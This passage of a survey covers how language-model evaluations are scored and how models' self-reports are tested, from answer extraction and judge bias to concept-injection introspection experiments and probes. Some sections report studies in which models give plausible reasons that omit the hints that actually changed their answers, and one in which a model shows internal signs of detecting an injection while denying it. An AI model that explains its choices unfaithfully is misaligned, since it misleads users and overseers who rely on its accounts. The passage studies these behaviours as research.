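Another problem arises when the researcher leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probabilities the model gives to their full text. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but a model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which is equally sensible but not on the list. "Whirlpool bath" can then have a lower probability than a wrong option such as "puddle".

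One correction divides an answer's probability after the question by its probability after a neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". Suppose "puddle" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and 0.002 after the neutral phrase, while "whirlpool bath" has 0.01 and 0.0001. The question makes "puddle" 10 times as likely and "whirlpool bath" 100 times as likely, so "whirlpool bath" gets the higher score. With the largest GPT-3 model, this correction raised accuracy on OpenbookQA from 33.2 to 58.0 percent but lowered it on HellaSwag from 57.6 to 53.5 percent.

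Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when competing wordings could change which option scores highest. If the top two options have probabilities of 0.55 and 0.35, only 0.10 is left for everything else. Even if all of that belonged to other wordings of the second option, its total would be 0.45, still below 0.55.

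Competing wordings could have changed at most 5 percent of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions when the prompt listed the options and included two worked examples. Under these conditions, Holtzman's correction usually lowered accuracy. The correction is now mainly of historical interest for such models, but competing wordings can still affect tests that compare answers not listed in the prompt, such as Hu and Frank's tests of base models.

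### Refusals and hedged answers

First-token scoring records an answer even when the model refuses to give one. Llama2-7b-Chat refused every question in MMLU's section on moral scenarios, but first-token scoring still assigned it an answer to each one. It also refused 51.4 percent of the opinion questions, so more than half of the answers in a first-token survey of its "opinions" would be to questions it refused to answer.

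To correct this, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort written replies to the opinion questions into the available options, with refusals as a separate category. It was right on 99 percent of the replies held back for testing, compared with 55 percent for simple text matching. A more recent test, *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026), tells models they may answer "ABSTAIN", so they can decline in a form the scorer recognises.

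Hedged answers are harder to score. Recording "Probably B, though C is defensible" as B discards the doubt. A middle grade, like the "partial challenge" in BullshitBench, preserves some of it. Researchers should decide how to score such answers before they see the results, since a later decision could favour one model.

### Extraction rules

Most scorers of written answers use a rule to find the final answer in the text. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, describe how such a rule misled them when they compared several models with versions they had trained to reason in Greek. Their prompt asked for the answer on a new line, in the form "The answer is" followed by a letter, but the scorer searched the whole reply and recorded the last option mentioned.

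When a model gave the right answer and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer marked the explanation instead of the answer. This put wordy models at a disadvantage to terse ones. On one set of questions, it gave the Greek-trained model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, which disappeared when the scorer looked for the requested line first.

Taking the last answer in a response works when the model reasons before answering but fails when it explains its answer afterwards. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes the last boxed answer because a model may state a provisional answer while reasoning and change it later. A marked answer line or box helps whether the reasoning comes before or after the answer, because the scorer can ignore letters mentioned elsewhere.

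Kirouane and Petrocheilos found other errors of this kind. In Greek, "17.500" means seventeen thousand five hundred, but their program read it as 17.5. This affected only five of 1,100 mathematics answers. The answer format had a larger effect on commonsense questions, where their trained models seemed to have lost 3.0 points. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and requested only a letter, the models showed a gain of 1.7 points.

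Leaving out the answer line can also make a model look less able than it is. One trained version of GPT-OSS-20B omitted the line on 34.9 percent of mathematics questions and scored 74.6 percent, compared with 90.7 percent for the original model. On questions where it included the line, it scored 92.2 percent. That score may be higher partly because the model omitted the line more often on hard questions, but poor formatting probably explains much of the drop from the original model's score.

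Failures like these distort comparisons because they affect models unequally. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU, a fixed extraction rule found no answer in 94.1 percent of replies from the smallest EuroLLM model and 1.2 percent from the next size up. A plot of their scores against size would mostly show which model followed the format. Rigid extraction also affected the experiments on wording by Hua and colleagues and by Mehta.

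One remedy is to score the same replies with a strict rule and a tolerant one, as *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* does. Any difference between the scores comes from formatting. Another is to have a language model extract the answer, but that model may also correct the answer. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) describes a task where models had to join the last letters of several words. Some put hyphens or spaces between the letters, and the extracting model could turn a wrong answer into a right one by removing them.

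### Judge models

Judge models can handle unexpected wording, but they may be biased, for example towards the first of two replies they compare. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) collected about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges, including models released as late as March 2026.

Position bias can be measured by showing a judge each pair of replies in both orders. A judge with no preference for a position would choose the first reply exactly half the time. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were within half a percentage point of this, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave almost the same verdicts when the test was repeated. This repeatability is not evidence of accuracy, because a judge that always chose the first reply would also give the same verdicts every time.

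The usual correction is to judge each pair in both orders and count a win only if the verdict stays the same. The researchers found little support for an older concern that judges favour longer replies. The correlation between length and verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although they tested only one set of judging instructions.

Judges can also be too lenient. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026), a human check showed that the judge was accepting wrong multiple-choice answers, so the researchers switched to an extraction rule for those and kept the judge for free-text answers.

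### Telling a yes-bias from an inability to judge

A score can mislead even if the scorer has read every answer correctly. Suppose a model calls 90 percent of grammatical sentences "grammatical", but also 70 percent of ungrammatical ones. It is right about 90 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, so with equal numbers of each, its accuracy is 60 percent. That figure alone does not show whether the model can barely distinguish the two groups or can distinguish them but answers "grammatical" too readily.

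Signal detection theory separates these two explanations. It assumes that each sentence gives the model some evidence that the sentence is grammatical, and that the model outputs "grammatical" when this evidence exceeds a threshold. The evidence follows one bell curve for grammatical sentences and another for ungrammatical ones, with the grammatical curve centred higher. The equal-variance version assumes that both curves have the same width.

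Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. A negative c means that the model leans towards "yes". Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

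d' = z(0.90) − z(0.70) = 1.28 − 0.52 = 0.76

c = −½ × [z(0.90) + z(0.70)] = −½ × (1.28 + 0.52) = −0.90

The model can therefore tell the sentences apart to some extent, but it is strongly biased towards "yes". Moving its threshold to the midpoint would raise its accuracy to only about 65 percent, so the bias explains only part of its poor score.

Showing both sentences together and asking which is better removes the need for a threshold. The model only has to pick the sentence with more evidence. The difference between two independent pieces of evidence has √2 times the standard deviation of one, so the theory predicts

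share correct = Φ(d' / √2) = Φ(0.54) ≈ 0.70

where Φ converts a position on the curve back into a proportion. The table compares this model with three other invented ones.

| "Yes" to good sentences | "Yes" to bad sentences | Accuracy | d' | c | Predicted accuracy on pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 70% | 60% | 0.76 | −0.90 | 70% |
| 30% | 10% | 60% | 0.76 | +0.90 | 70% |
| 60% | 40% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 | 64% |
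| 90% | 90% | 50% | 0 | −1.28 | 50% |

The top three models have the same accuracy for different reasons. The model that answers "yes" to 30 and 10 percent is as sensitive as the one in the worked example, but is biased towards "no". The one that answers "yes" to 60 and 40 percent is unbiased but less sensitive. The last model is biased towards "yes" and cannot tell the sentences apart, so showing it pairs would not help.

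The prediction of 70 percent assumes that the evidence for the two sentences varies independently. It probably doesn't in a minimal pair, because the two sentences share nearly all their words. If the correlation were 0.5, the same d' would predict about 78 percent. A much better score on minimal pairs than on single sentences is therefore compatible with the theory, and doesn't necessarily mean that the model knew more than its single-sentence answers showed.

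The formulas give a d' of only about 0.45 for the totals from Dentella and colleagues' three models, so the yes-bias described above does not fully explain the models' errors.

Dong and colleagues found real models that differ mainly in their criterion. On a test of when to use a software tool, Gemma-2-9B was 65 percent accurate and Phi-3.5-mini was 64 percent accurate. Gemma rarely used the tool even when it should have, so it would do better by using it more often. Phi used the tool on most questions, including many where it shouldn't have, and would do better by using it less.

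A model may also tend to answer "no" because it prefers the word itself. To test this, the researchers asked 16 models both whether using a tool was a wise choice and whether it was a mistake. A cautious model should say "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second, whereas a model that prefers the word "no" will say it to both. Four models had a strong preference for "no" that accounted for most of their apparent caution. The other 12 were still cautious after the researchers adjusted for such a preference.

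The theory fits language models reasonably well. In *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged whether texts were written by AI. Telling them that 80 percent of the texts were AI-written, instead of 20 percent, should change the criterion but not sensitivity (d'). The criterion moved by an average of 1.19, and d' changed by 0.14 with no consistent direction. But in 24 of the 72 comparisons, the criterion did not move because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text. Yes-or-no answers then contain almost no information about sensitivity, and researchers have to compare the probabilities of "yes", as White and Arase did, or show the items in pairs.

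### Checks on a score

The simplest way to find extraction errors is to read a sample of raw replies next to the recorded answers. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked 100 replies this way, with a model flagging possible errors and a person reviewing them, and found one clear error and one ambiguous case. Even if a sample of 100 contains no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. Researchers should sample each model separately, since an extraction rule that works for one may fail for another. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026) uses hand-checked replies to correct the final scores statistically for the extractor's remaining errors.

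Swapping the order of the options shows how far a score depends on position. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) hid the text of 400 legal questions and put each correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. A model that ignores what the options say might choose A 70 percent of the time and the other letters 10 percent each. It would score 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent in the four positions, an average of 25 percent. Any other fixed preference among the letters would give the same average. An average above 25 percent means that something in the options' text helps the model pick the answer, and shuffling the options won't remove that clue.

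Researchers need to count unreadable answers separately because the score depends on how they treat them. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the scorer can't read the other 20 answers. The model's score is 75 percent if the researcher leaves those out and 60 percent if they count as wrong. If a person could read them, the score might be anywhere from 60 to 80 percent. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* leaves such answers out and reports their share separately. The multilingual study counts them as wrong, which makes little difference because they are only 1.5 percent of its 345,600 multiple-choice replies.

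When researchers compare a judge with human raters, percent agreement is not enough. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a judge agreed with the researchers on whether 102 of 105 descriptions were faithful. But it had called every description faithful, so it missed all three inaccurate ones. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.

Norman and colleagues warn that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies, corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.48. Correcting for chance doesn't explain the whole drop, because if verdicts were split evenly between the two replies and ties, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The two numbers were probably calculated on different sets of pairs, since the agreement figure leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while the kappa apparently includes them.

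People also disagree with each other, so a judge's agreement with human raters should be compared with the raters' agreement among themselves. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made this comparison for judges of code summaries, code readability and descriptions of code changes. They held out each rater in turn and measured how well that person agreed with the median of the others. The best judges from three earlier studies all did worse than this human baseline overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 as judges did not consistently improve the results.

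Choosing items because raters disagree about them automatically lowers those raters' agreement, while the judge plays no part in the choice. This can make a judge look better than people, as the older judges did on some disputed items. When He and colleagues put a held-out person in the judge's place on the disputed code summaries, that person showed the same apparent advantage.

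## Experiments on what models say about themselves

Researchers also ask models how sure they are, why they chose an answer, or what is happening inside them, and call the responses self-reports. Researchers can check a model's judgment of whether a sentence is grammatical against an answer key, but to check a self-report, they need a separate measurement of whatever the model is describing.

Psychologists have the same problem with people. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that what people say about their own thinking can be good evidence under the right conditions. People who think aloud while solving a problem mostly report what they are attending to at that moment. Their reports are less reliable when they are asked about something they never attended to, such as the causes of their behaviour, because they then have to infer an answer.

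Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977 how wrong such inferences can be. In one of their studies, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own choices with the same common-sense theories an onlooker would use.

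A language model can draw on the many self-descriptions in its training text to produce a plausible self-report, so such a report is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Many of the experiments test for privileged access, which is information a model has about itself that an outside observer, or a very similar model, would lack.

| Kind of self-report | Example question | What researchers can compare it with |
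| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence | How likely is your answer to be correct? | How often such answers are correct |
| Reasons | Why did you choose B? | Whether the choice changes when the supposed reason is removed |
| Own behaviour | Would your reply to this prompt start with a vowel? | The actual reply |
| Internal states | Do you detect an injected thought? | The model's activations, the numbers it computes internally |

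### Stated confidence

A model's confidence can be informative but badly calibrated. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and it reports 95 percent confidence in every correct answer and 85 percent in every wrong one. Its confidence separates right from wrong answers perfectly, but the answers given 85 percent confidence are never right. If the model instead reported 50 percent confidence in every answer, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

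In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that the probabilities large base models gave to multiple-choice options matched how often those options were correct. OpenAI reported the same for the base version of GPT-4 in 2023, but found that post-training made the match clearly worse. Confidence stated in words was even less accurate. Miao Xiong and colleagues found that models were overconfident, mostly giving figures between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five.

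The largest gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from very hard questions. In the first results for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions released in January 2025, leading models got fewer than 10 percent right, and their stated confidence was typically off by more than 80 percentage points. However, the creators had kept only questions that leading models of the time failed, which favours questions that models answer confidently but wrongly. The same models would have looked better calibrated on an ordinary exam. They are also out of date, so their results are little guide to how well current models are calibrated.

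A model's confidence can be accurate without privileged access, since an obscure question may look obscure to any model. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to test for privileged access. Researchers train one model to predict which questions it will get right, train a second model to make the same predictions about the first, and compare their accuracy. The paper cites one such comparison, by Kadavath and colleagues, and describes its results as mixed but generally positive.

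To decide which answers to trust, a user only needs to know how often the model has been right on similar questions when it stated a given level of confidence. This doesn't require the model to have privileged access to its own internal states. Post-training can change how stated confidence relates to accuracy, so the comparison has to be repeated for each new model.

### Reasons that leave out the cause

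Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. Gemini listed six steps, from brainstorming to revision, and wrote that it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. Comșa and Shanahan think the model was imitating how human writers describe their work.

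The reasons a model invents for its answers are usually hard to spot, so researchers add something likely to change the answer and check whether the model mentions it. They ask the same question twice, once without a hint and once with a hint toward a particular option. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and an honest explanation should mention the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude would mention cues in the prompt that influenced their answers. Some prompts included a user's suggested answer, and in others the correct option in every worked example was A. These cues lowered accuracy by up to 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 of the models' explanations that supported the answer the cue pointed to, and only one mentioned the cue. The others gave ordinary-looking arguments for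 the wrong answer.

In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on models that reason in writing before they answer. Their hints included a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 mentioned it 39 percent.

At such rates, a model's failure to mention a hint is only weak evidence that the hint had no influence. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a hint influenced an answer, and that the model mentions the hint in 25 percent of the cases where it did and in none of the cases where it didn't. If the model doesn't mention the hint, the chance that the hint had an influence falls only to 43 percent. A mention is much stronger evidence of influence, at least if the model rarely mentions hints that had no effect.

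More recent work shows that models can also accurately report the basis of their choices. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained Qwen3 models to make choices for 100 fictitious characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had random weights for five attributes, such as noise and price. The training data contained only the choices, not the weights. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much each attribute mattered and compared its answers with the weights implied by its choices. The model could not work out the right answers from common sense because the weights were random.

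The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, learned to choose well before it could describe its choices accurately. After 1,000 training steps, the correlation between its choices and the intended weights was 0.82, but the correlation between its reports and its choices was only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. Smaller models learned to choose about as well, but never learned to report accurately when all their layers were trained. The reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters correlated negatively with their choices.

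Atkinson and colleagues then looked for an internal sign of accurate reporting. They estimated how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to the choices and to the reports, and compared the two patterns. The similarity averaged 0.34 in 32 accurate reporters and 0.08 in 32 inaccurate ones, which suggests that accurate reports use the same stored preferences as the choices. But every accurate reporter was built on the later version of the model and every inaccurate one on the earlier version, so the extra training may explain part of the difference.

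A model's stated reason is good evidence of what caused its answer when changing that factor also changes the answer. If the stated reason for rejecting a job applicant is lack of experience, a researcher can add experience to the application and ask again. To find unstated causes, the researcher also has to change other details, such as the applicant's name.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

Self-predictions are easier to check, because the researcher can run the prompt and see what the model does. Binder and colleagues asked models questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts the models had not yet answered. They asked for a property of the response because a model could give the response itself by answering the prompt. The models had to predict without writing out their reasoning.

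Before fine-tuning, the models did little better than always guessing the most common result. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy on new datasets from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. To test for privileged access, they trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour was predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
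| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour with further training that included no self-predictions. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4 percent of the time and its old behaviour 21.7 percent of the time. The researchers suggest that a model may simulate its response internally and then identify the property in question.

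This would explain why the models failed on questions about long responses, such as what they would name the main character in a story. The models also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when the user pushed back, a question of more practical interest. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5 percent accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5 percent.

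Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) proposed another possible explanation for the advantage in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and each may be poorly suited to learning to predict the other's behavior. A stricter test is whether a model can predict its own behavior better than a nearly identical model can. They ran this test on 21 open models with 1.5 to 405 billion parameters and no special training. Some differed only in the random seed used to train them.

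The main experiment used pairs of sentences, 670 from BLiMP and 378 from examples in a linguistics journal. For each pair, the researchers calculated how strongly a model preferred the good sentence by direct measurement:

ΔDirect = log P(good sentence) − log P(bad sentence)

They also asked the model to answer "1" or "2", using eight different wordings. Some wordings asked which of two sentences was better, and others asked about one sentence at a time. When both sentences appeared, the researchers averaged over the two orders to cancel any preference for one of the digits:

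ΔMeta = ½ × [log (P("1") / P("2")) with the good sentence first + log (P("2") / P("1")) with the good sentence second]

Suppose a model gives "1" a probability of 0.7 when the good sentence comes first and 0.6 when it comes second. The two terms are 0.85 and −0.41, and ΔMeta is their average, 0.22. The model leans towards "1" in both orders but slightly prefers the good sentence.

Both methods were accurate, and only the largest models did better when asked. But the methods agreed poorly about individual pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.25. If each method were right on 90 percent of pairs and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on 82 percent, and kappa would be 0. A kappa of 0.25 would raise the agreement only to 86.5 percent. Asking the models and comparing probabilities therefore mostly gave wrong results on different pairs.

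Low agreement alone doesn't rule out privileged access, since a model's answers might still match its own probabilities better than they match another model's. To test this, Song and colleagues took the 294 pairs on which at least 5 percent of the models disagreed, and correlated each model's ΔMeta with every model's ΔDirect, including its own. Similar models should predict each other fairly well, so they controlled for similarity using the correlation between two models' ΔDirect scores. Privileged access would appear as a stronger correlation between a model's answers and its own probabilities than similarity would predict.

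The first experiment showed no advantage for models predicting themselves. The correlation never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model, and it depended on how similar the two models were. After the correction for similarity, models did slightly worse at predicting themselves than expected. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in Wikipedia articles, news, nonsense sentences and random word sequences, gave the same result.

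The comparison between models that differ only in their random seed could hardly have detected a model's access to its own probabilities. If two models assign nearly the same probabilities, one model's answers will match both sets about equally well, with or without such access. An advantage in matching its own probabilities would have been easier to detect in comparisons between less similar models, but none appeared there either.

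The results of the two studies are compatible. Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and never compared a model with a nearly identical one, while Song and colleagues tested models without this training on the probabilities they assign to sentences. A model's answer about a sentence is therefore evidence about its knowledge of grammar, but not a direct measure of its probabilities, as Hu and Levy had also concluded.

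Running the prompt is nearly always better than asking the model to predict its response. Self-predictions are useful mainly for situations that are too rare or costly to stage. Researchers should then report how accurate the model's predictions were in similar situations they could stage, and how well another model predicted the same behaviour.

### Detecting an injected concept

Researchers can't look up the right answer when a model describes an internal state, but they can create a state and see whether the model reports it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, does this with concept injection. Lindsey records the model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words to get a pattern for "bread". Lindsey then tells the model that a researcher can inject thoughts into its network, and asks whether it detects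 one and what it is about. On some trials, Lindsey adds the pattern to the model's activations, while the text stays the same as on trials without the injection.

Lindsey sets four criteria for a report that demonstrates introspective awareness.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The description is true | Claiming knowledge that the model lacks |
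| Grounding | The description would change if the state changed | Saying "I am a transformer" only because training taught it |
| Internality | The model doesn't infer the state from its own earlier output | Concluding from its own strange replies that someone has manipulated it |
| Metacognitive representation | The model registers the state before describing it | Completing "I am thinking about" with "love" because an injection made that word likely |

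Comșa and Shanahan use a looser definition of introspection. They count a model's judgment that its temperature setting is low, based on the style of its own text, as a minimal case. This judgment would fail the test of internality, and another model could make it from the same text.

Claude Opus 4.1, the best model Lindsey tested, succeeded on about 20 percent of trials when the injection used the most effective layer and strength. To succeed, it had to report an injected thought before writing the concept's name, and identify the concept correctly. The publicly released models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so false alarms can't explain the 20 percent.

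The model still failed in most trials. In one case, it responded to an injection of "ocean" with "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the model ramble about the concept. To check whether injections simply make a model say "yes", Lindsey also asked unrelated questions whose answer was "no", and the rate of "yes" answers did not rise.

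These results support the first three criteria. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the fourth, arguing that an urge to say "bread" isn't enough to determine whether an injection took place.

### What the model detects

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported an injection on 53.9 percent of trials but named the right concept on only 13.9 percent. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8 percent were "apple". Llama's most common wrong guess was also "apple", and neither model's wrong guesses were related to the injected concept.

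The researchers conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. When a model guesses the concept correctly, it may be because the injection makes that concept more likely to come up in the reply. The researchers compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may sense that something has happened and then make up the details.

Their extra controls also revealed more false claims than Lindsey's had. Under injection, Qwen sometimes reported that it felt as if it had hands (29 percent of the time at one setting) or that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow (16.3 percent). At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had. Its reports of its own injection were clearly more frequent than all these false claims only at some layers.

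*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) argues that privileged access isn't enough for introspection in a strong sense. All of a model's processing uses its internal states, but to introspect, the model must also represent something about those states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports would be accurate, grounded and independent of earlier output, but nobody would call this self-monitoring.

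In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model could succeed just by detecting that something was odd. Singh and colleagues tested for this by adding trials with no injection but with a prompt saying that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often classified these trials as injections. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably distinguish injections from manipulated prompts.

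In some experiments, models learn from examples to predict labels that researchers have derived from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input words did about as well as the models or better, so success on these tasks doesn't require privileged access to those activations.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which Lindsey co-wrote, traced how Gemma 3 27B comes to report an injection. The study found "gate" features in later layers that push the model towards answering "No". An injection activates many features in earlier layers, which together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their values in trials without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent.

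The mechanism seems to develop in post-training. The base version of Gemma answered "yes" about 40 percent of the time with or without an injection, so its answers did not indicate whether there had been one. OLMo 3.1 32B first became able to tell the two kinds of trial apart when training began to contrast better responses with worse ones.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the task harder to pass just by tending to answer "yes". They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or at none, and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model could not use its own output as a clue.

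| Model | Correct position named after an injection | "None" answered without an injection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time. The scores are higher than they would be for arbitrary concepts, because Zou and colleagues kept the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. One group of components mainly controlled whether the model named a position, and another controlled which position it named. The researchers copied the first group's output from an injection at one position and the second group's output from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the second group 38 to 40 percent of the time and the position used for the first group 3 to 5 percent of the time.

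In reply to Singh's objection, Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an internal anomaly is itself a form of introspection, provided that the report meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" means. They also checked that models did not name the concept's position when it was written into the text without an injection. This is a milder test than telling a model that it is obsessed with the concept, so it doesn't rule out a general detector of anything odd. Macar's circuit doesn't rule one out either, because it shows how a disturbance leads to a "yes" but not that the model represents the disturbance as its own.

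In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected patterns into one of nine sentences and asked OLMo 3 32B which one. Early in training, the model's answers were at chance (11.1 percent), but a linear probe on its activations found the sentence 98.3 percent of the time. By the end of base training, the model answered correctly 89.6 percent of the time. Even in a network with random weights, the probe scored 37.2 percent. The injections were four times as large as typical activations and left an obvious trace, so reporting them may be much easier than describing an ordinary state.

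### Reluctance to report a detection

A model may also detect an injection and deny it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, although its answers nearly always denied any injection. Adding a document arguing that AI introspection is possible raised the rate of reported detections from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

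When Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse requests, its reported detections rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent and its false alarms from 0 to 7.3 percent. In signal detection terms, the change may mainly have increased the model's bias toward answering "yes" rather than its sensitivity (d'). After the change, d' was 1.81. It can't be calculated for the original model, whose measured false-alarm rate was 0, but if the true rate was 0.1 percent, d' was already 1.85.

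If a model says it detects nothing, that is weak evidence that nothing was injected. A claim to detect something is stronger evidence if the model makes almost no false claims on control trials, including trials with strange prompts. Even then, it is evidence only that something is unusual, and researchers have to test separately whether the model can identify what it is. These experiments also don't show whether a model accurately describes its ordinary states, when nothing has been injected.

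### Rating an internal state with a number

Some researchers ask models to rate their ordinary states on a scale. Anthropic has used such ratings to assess its models' welfare. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) tested what these ratings measure in eight post-trained models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model had 100 conversations of ten turns. After every turn, they asked the model to rate from 0 to 9 how happy, interested, focused or impulsive it was, then deleted the question and answer so that they could not affect later turns.

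The rating was the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If a model gives 7 a probability of 0.6 and 8 a probability of 0.4, its rating is 7.4. The researchers compared the ratings with linear probes for the same four states. In separate tests, pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the model's replies, for example by making them happier, so the probes captured something relevant to behaviour.

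Ratings were much more closely related to probe scores taken at the start of the answer than to those taken before the question. Scores taken before the question had a clear positive relationship with ratings in only 13 of 32 combinations of model and state, and in those they explained 2.0 percent of the variation in ratings. Scores taken at the start of the answer had such a relationship in 19 combinations, where they explained 13.6 percent. Over the ten turns, ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose on average, while the probe scores for all three fell.

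Asking the question typically shifted the probe scores by 3.1 standard deviations, compared with the next ordinary message in the conversation. A question about the length of the last reply shifted them by the same amount, so mentioning feelings did not cause the shift. Even the 13.6 percent may overstate how well ratings reflect a state, because the activations at that point also contain the number the model is about to give.

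The ratings were also not specific to the state the model was asked about. Only 9 of the 32 ratings were more closely related to their own probe than to any of the other three. A model's ratings of itself also largely followed its ratings of the user. Pushing activations along a probe's direction changed the matching rating by 0.9 to 2.1 points on average, so the ratings are not arbitrary. Larger models' ratings did not match their state before the question any better than smaller models' ratings did.

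The researchers tested only one wording per state, and their probes may measure the emotion a reply expresses rather than an inner state. Even so, a rating that doesn't match even the tone of the model's last reply is a poor measure of how the model was doing. Before using such a rating as a measurement, researchers need to show that it tracks an independent measure of the state taken before the question, and that it tracks that state more closely than other states.

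## Comparing a model's answers with its internal states

Several of the experiments on self-reports used linear probes as the independent measure. Researchers also use probes when a model gets a question about the outside world wrong. The model may lack the information, or it may have it but not use it in the answer. To tell these cases apart, researchers train a probe to predict the right answer from the model's activations.

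### How researchers train and test a probe

As a model processes a text, each of its layers computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them. Researchers run labelled examples through the model, save the numbers from one layer at one token, and fit a simple classifier to them. The model itself stays unchanged. The classifier is usually a logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

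score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose there are only two activations, 1.5 and 1, with weights of 2 and −1, and b is 0. The score is 2, and the probe gives the label a probability of 0.88. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and examples further along it get higher scores.

A probe with thousands of activations as input and a few hundred training examples can fit almost any labels, even random ones. Researchers therefore have to test it on examples not used in training. They can then compare its accuracy with the accuracy of the model's answers.

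| | Answers are accurate | Answers are inaccurate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe is accurate | The information is present and probably used | The information may be present without reaching the answer |
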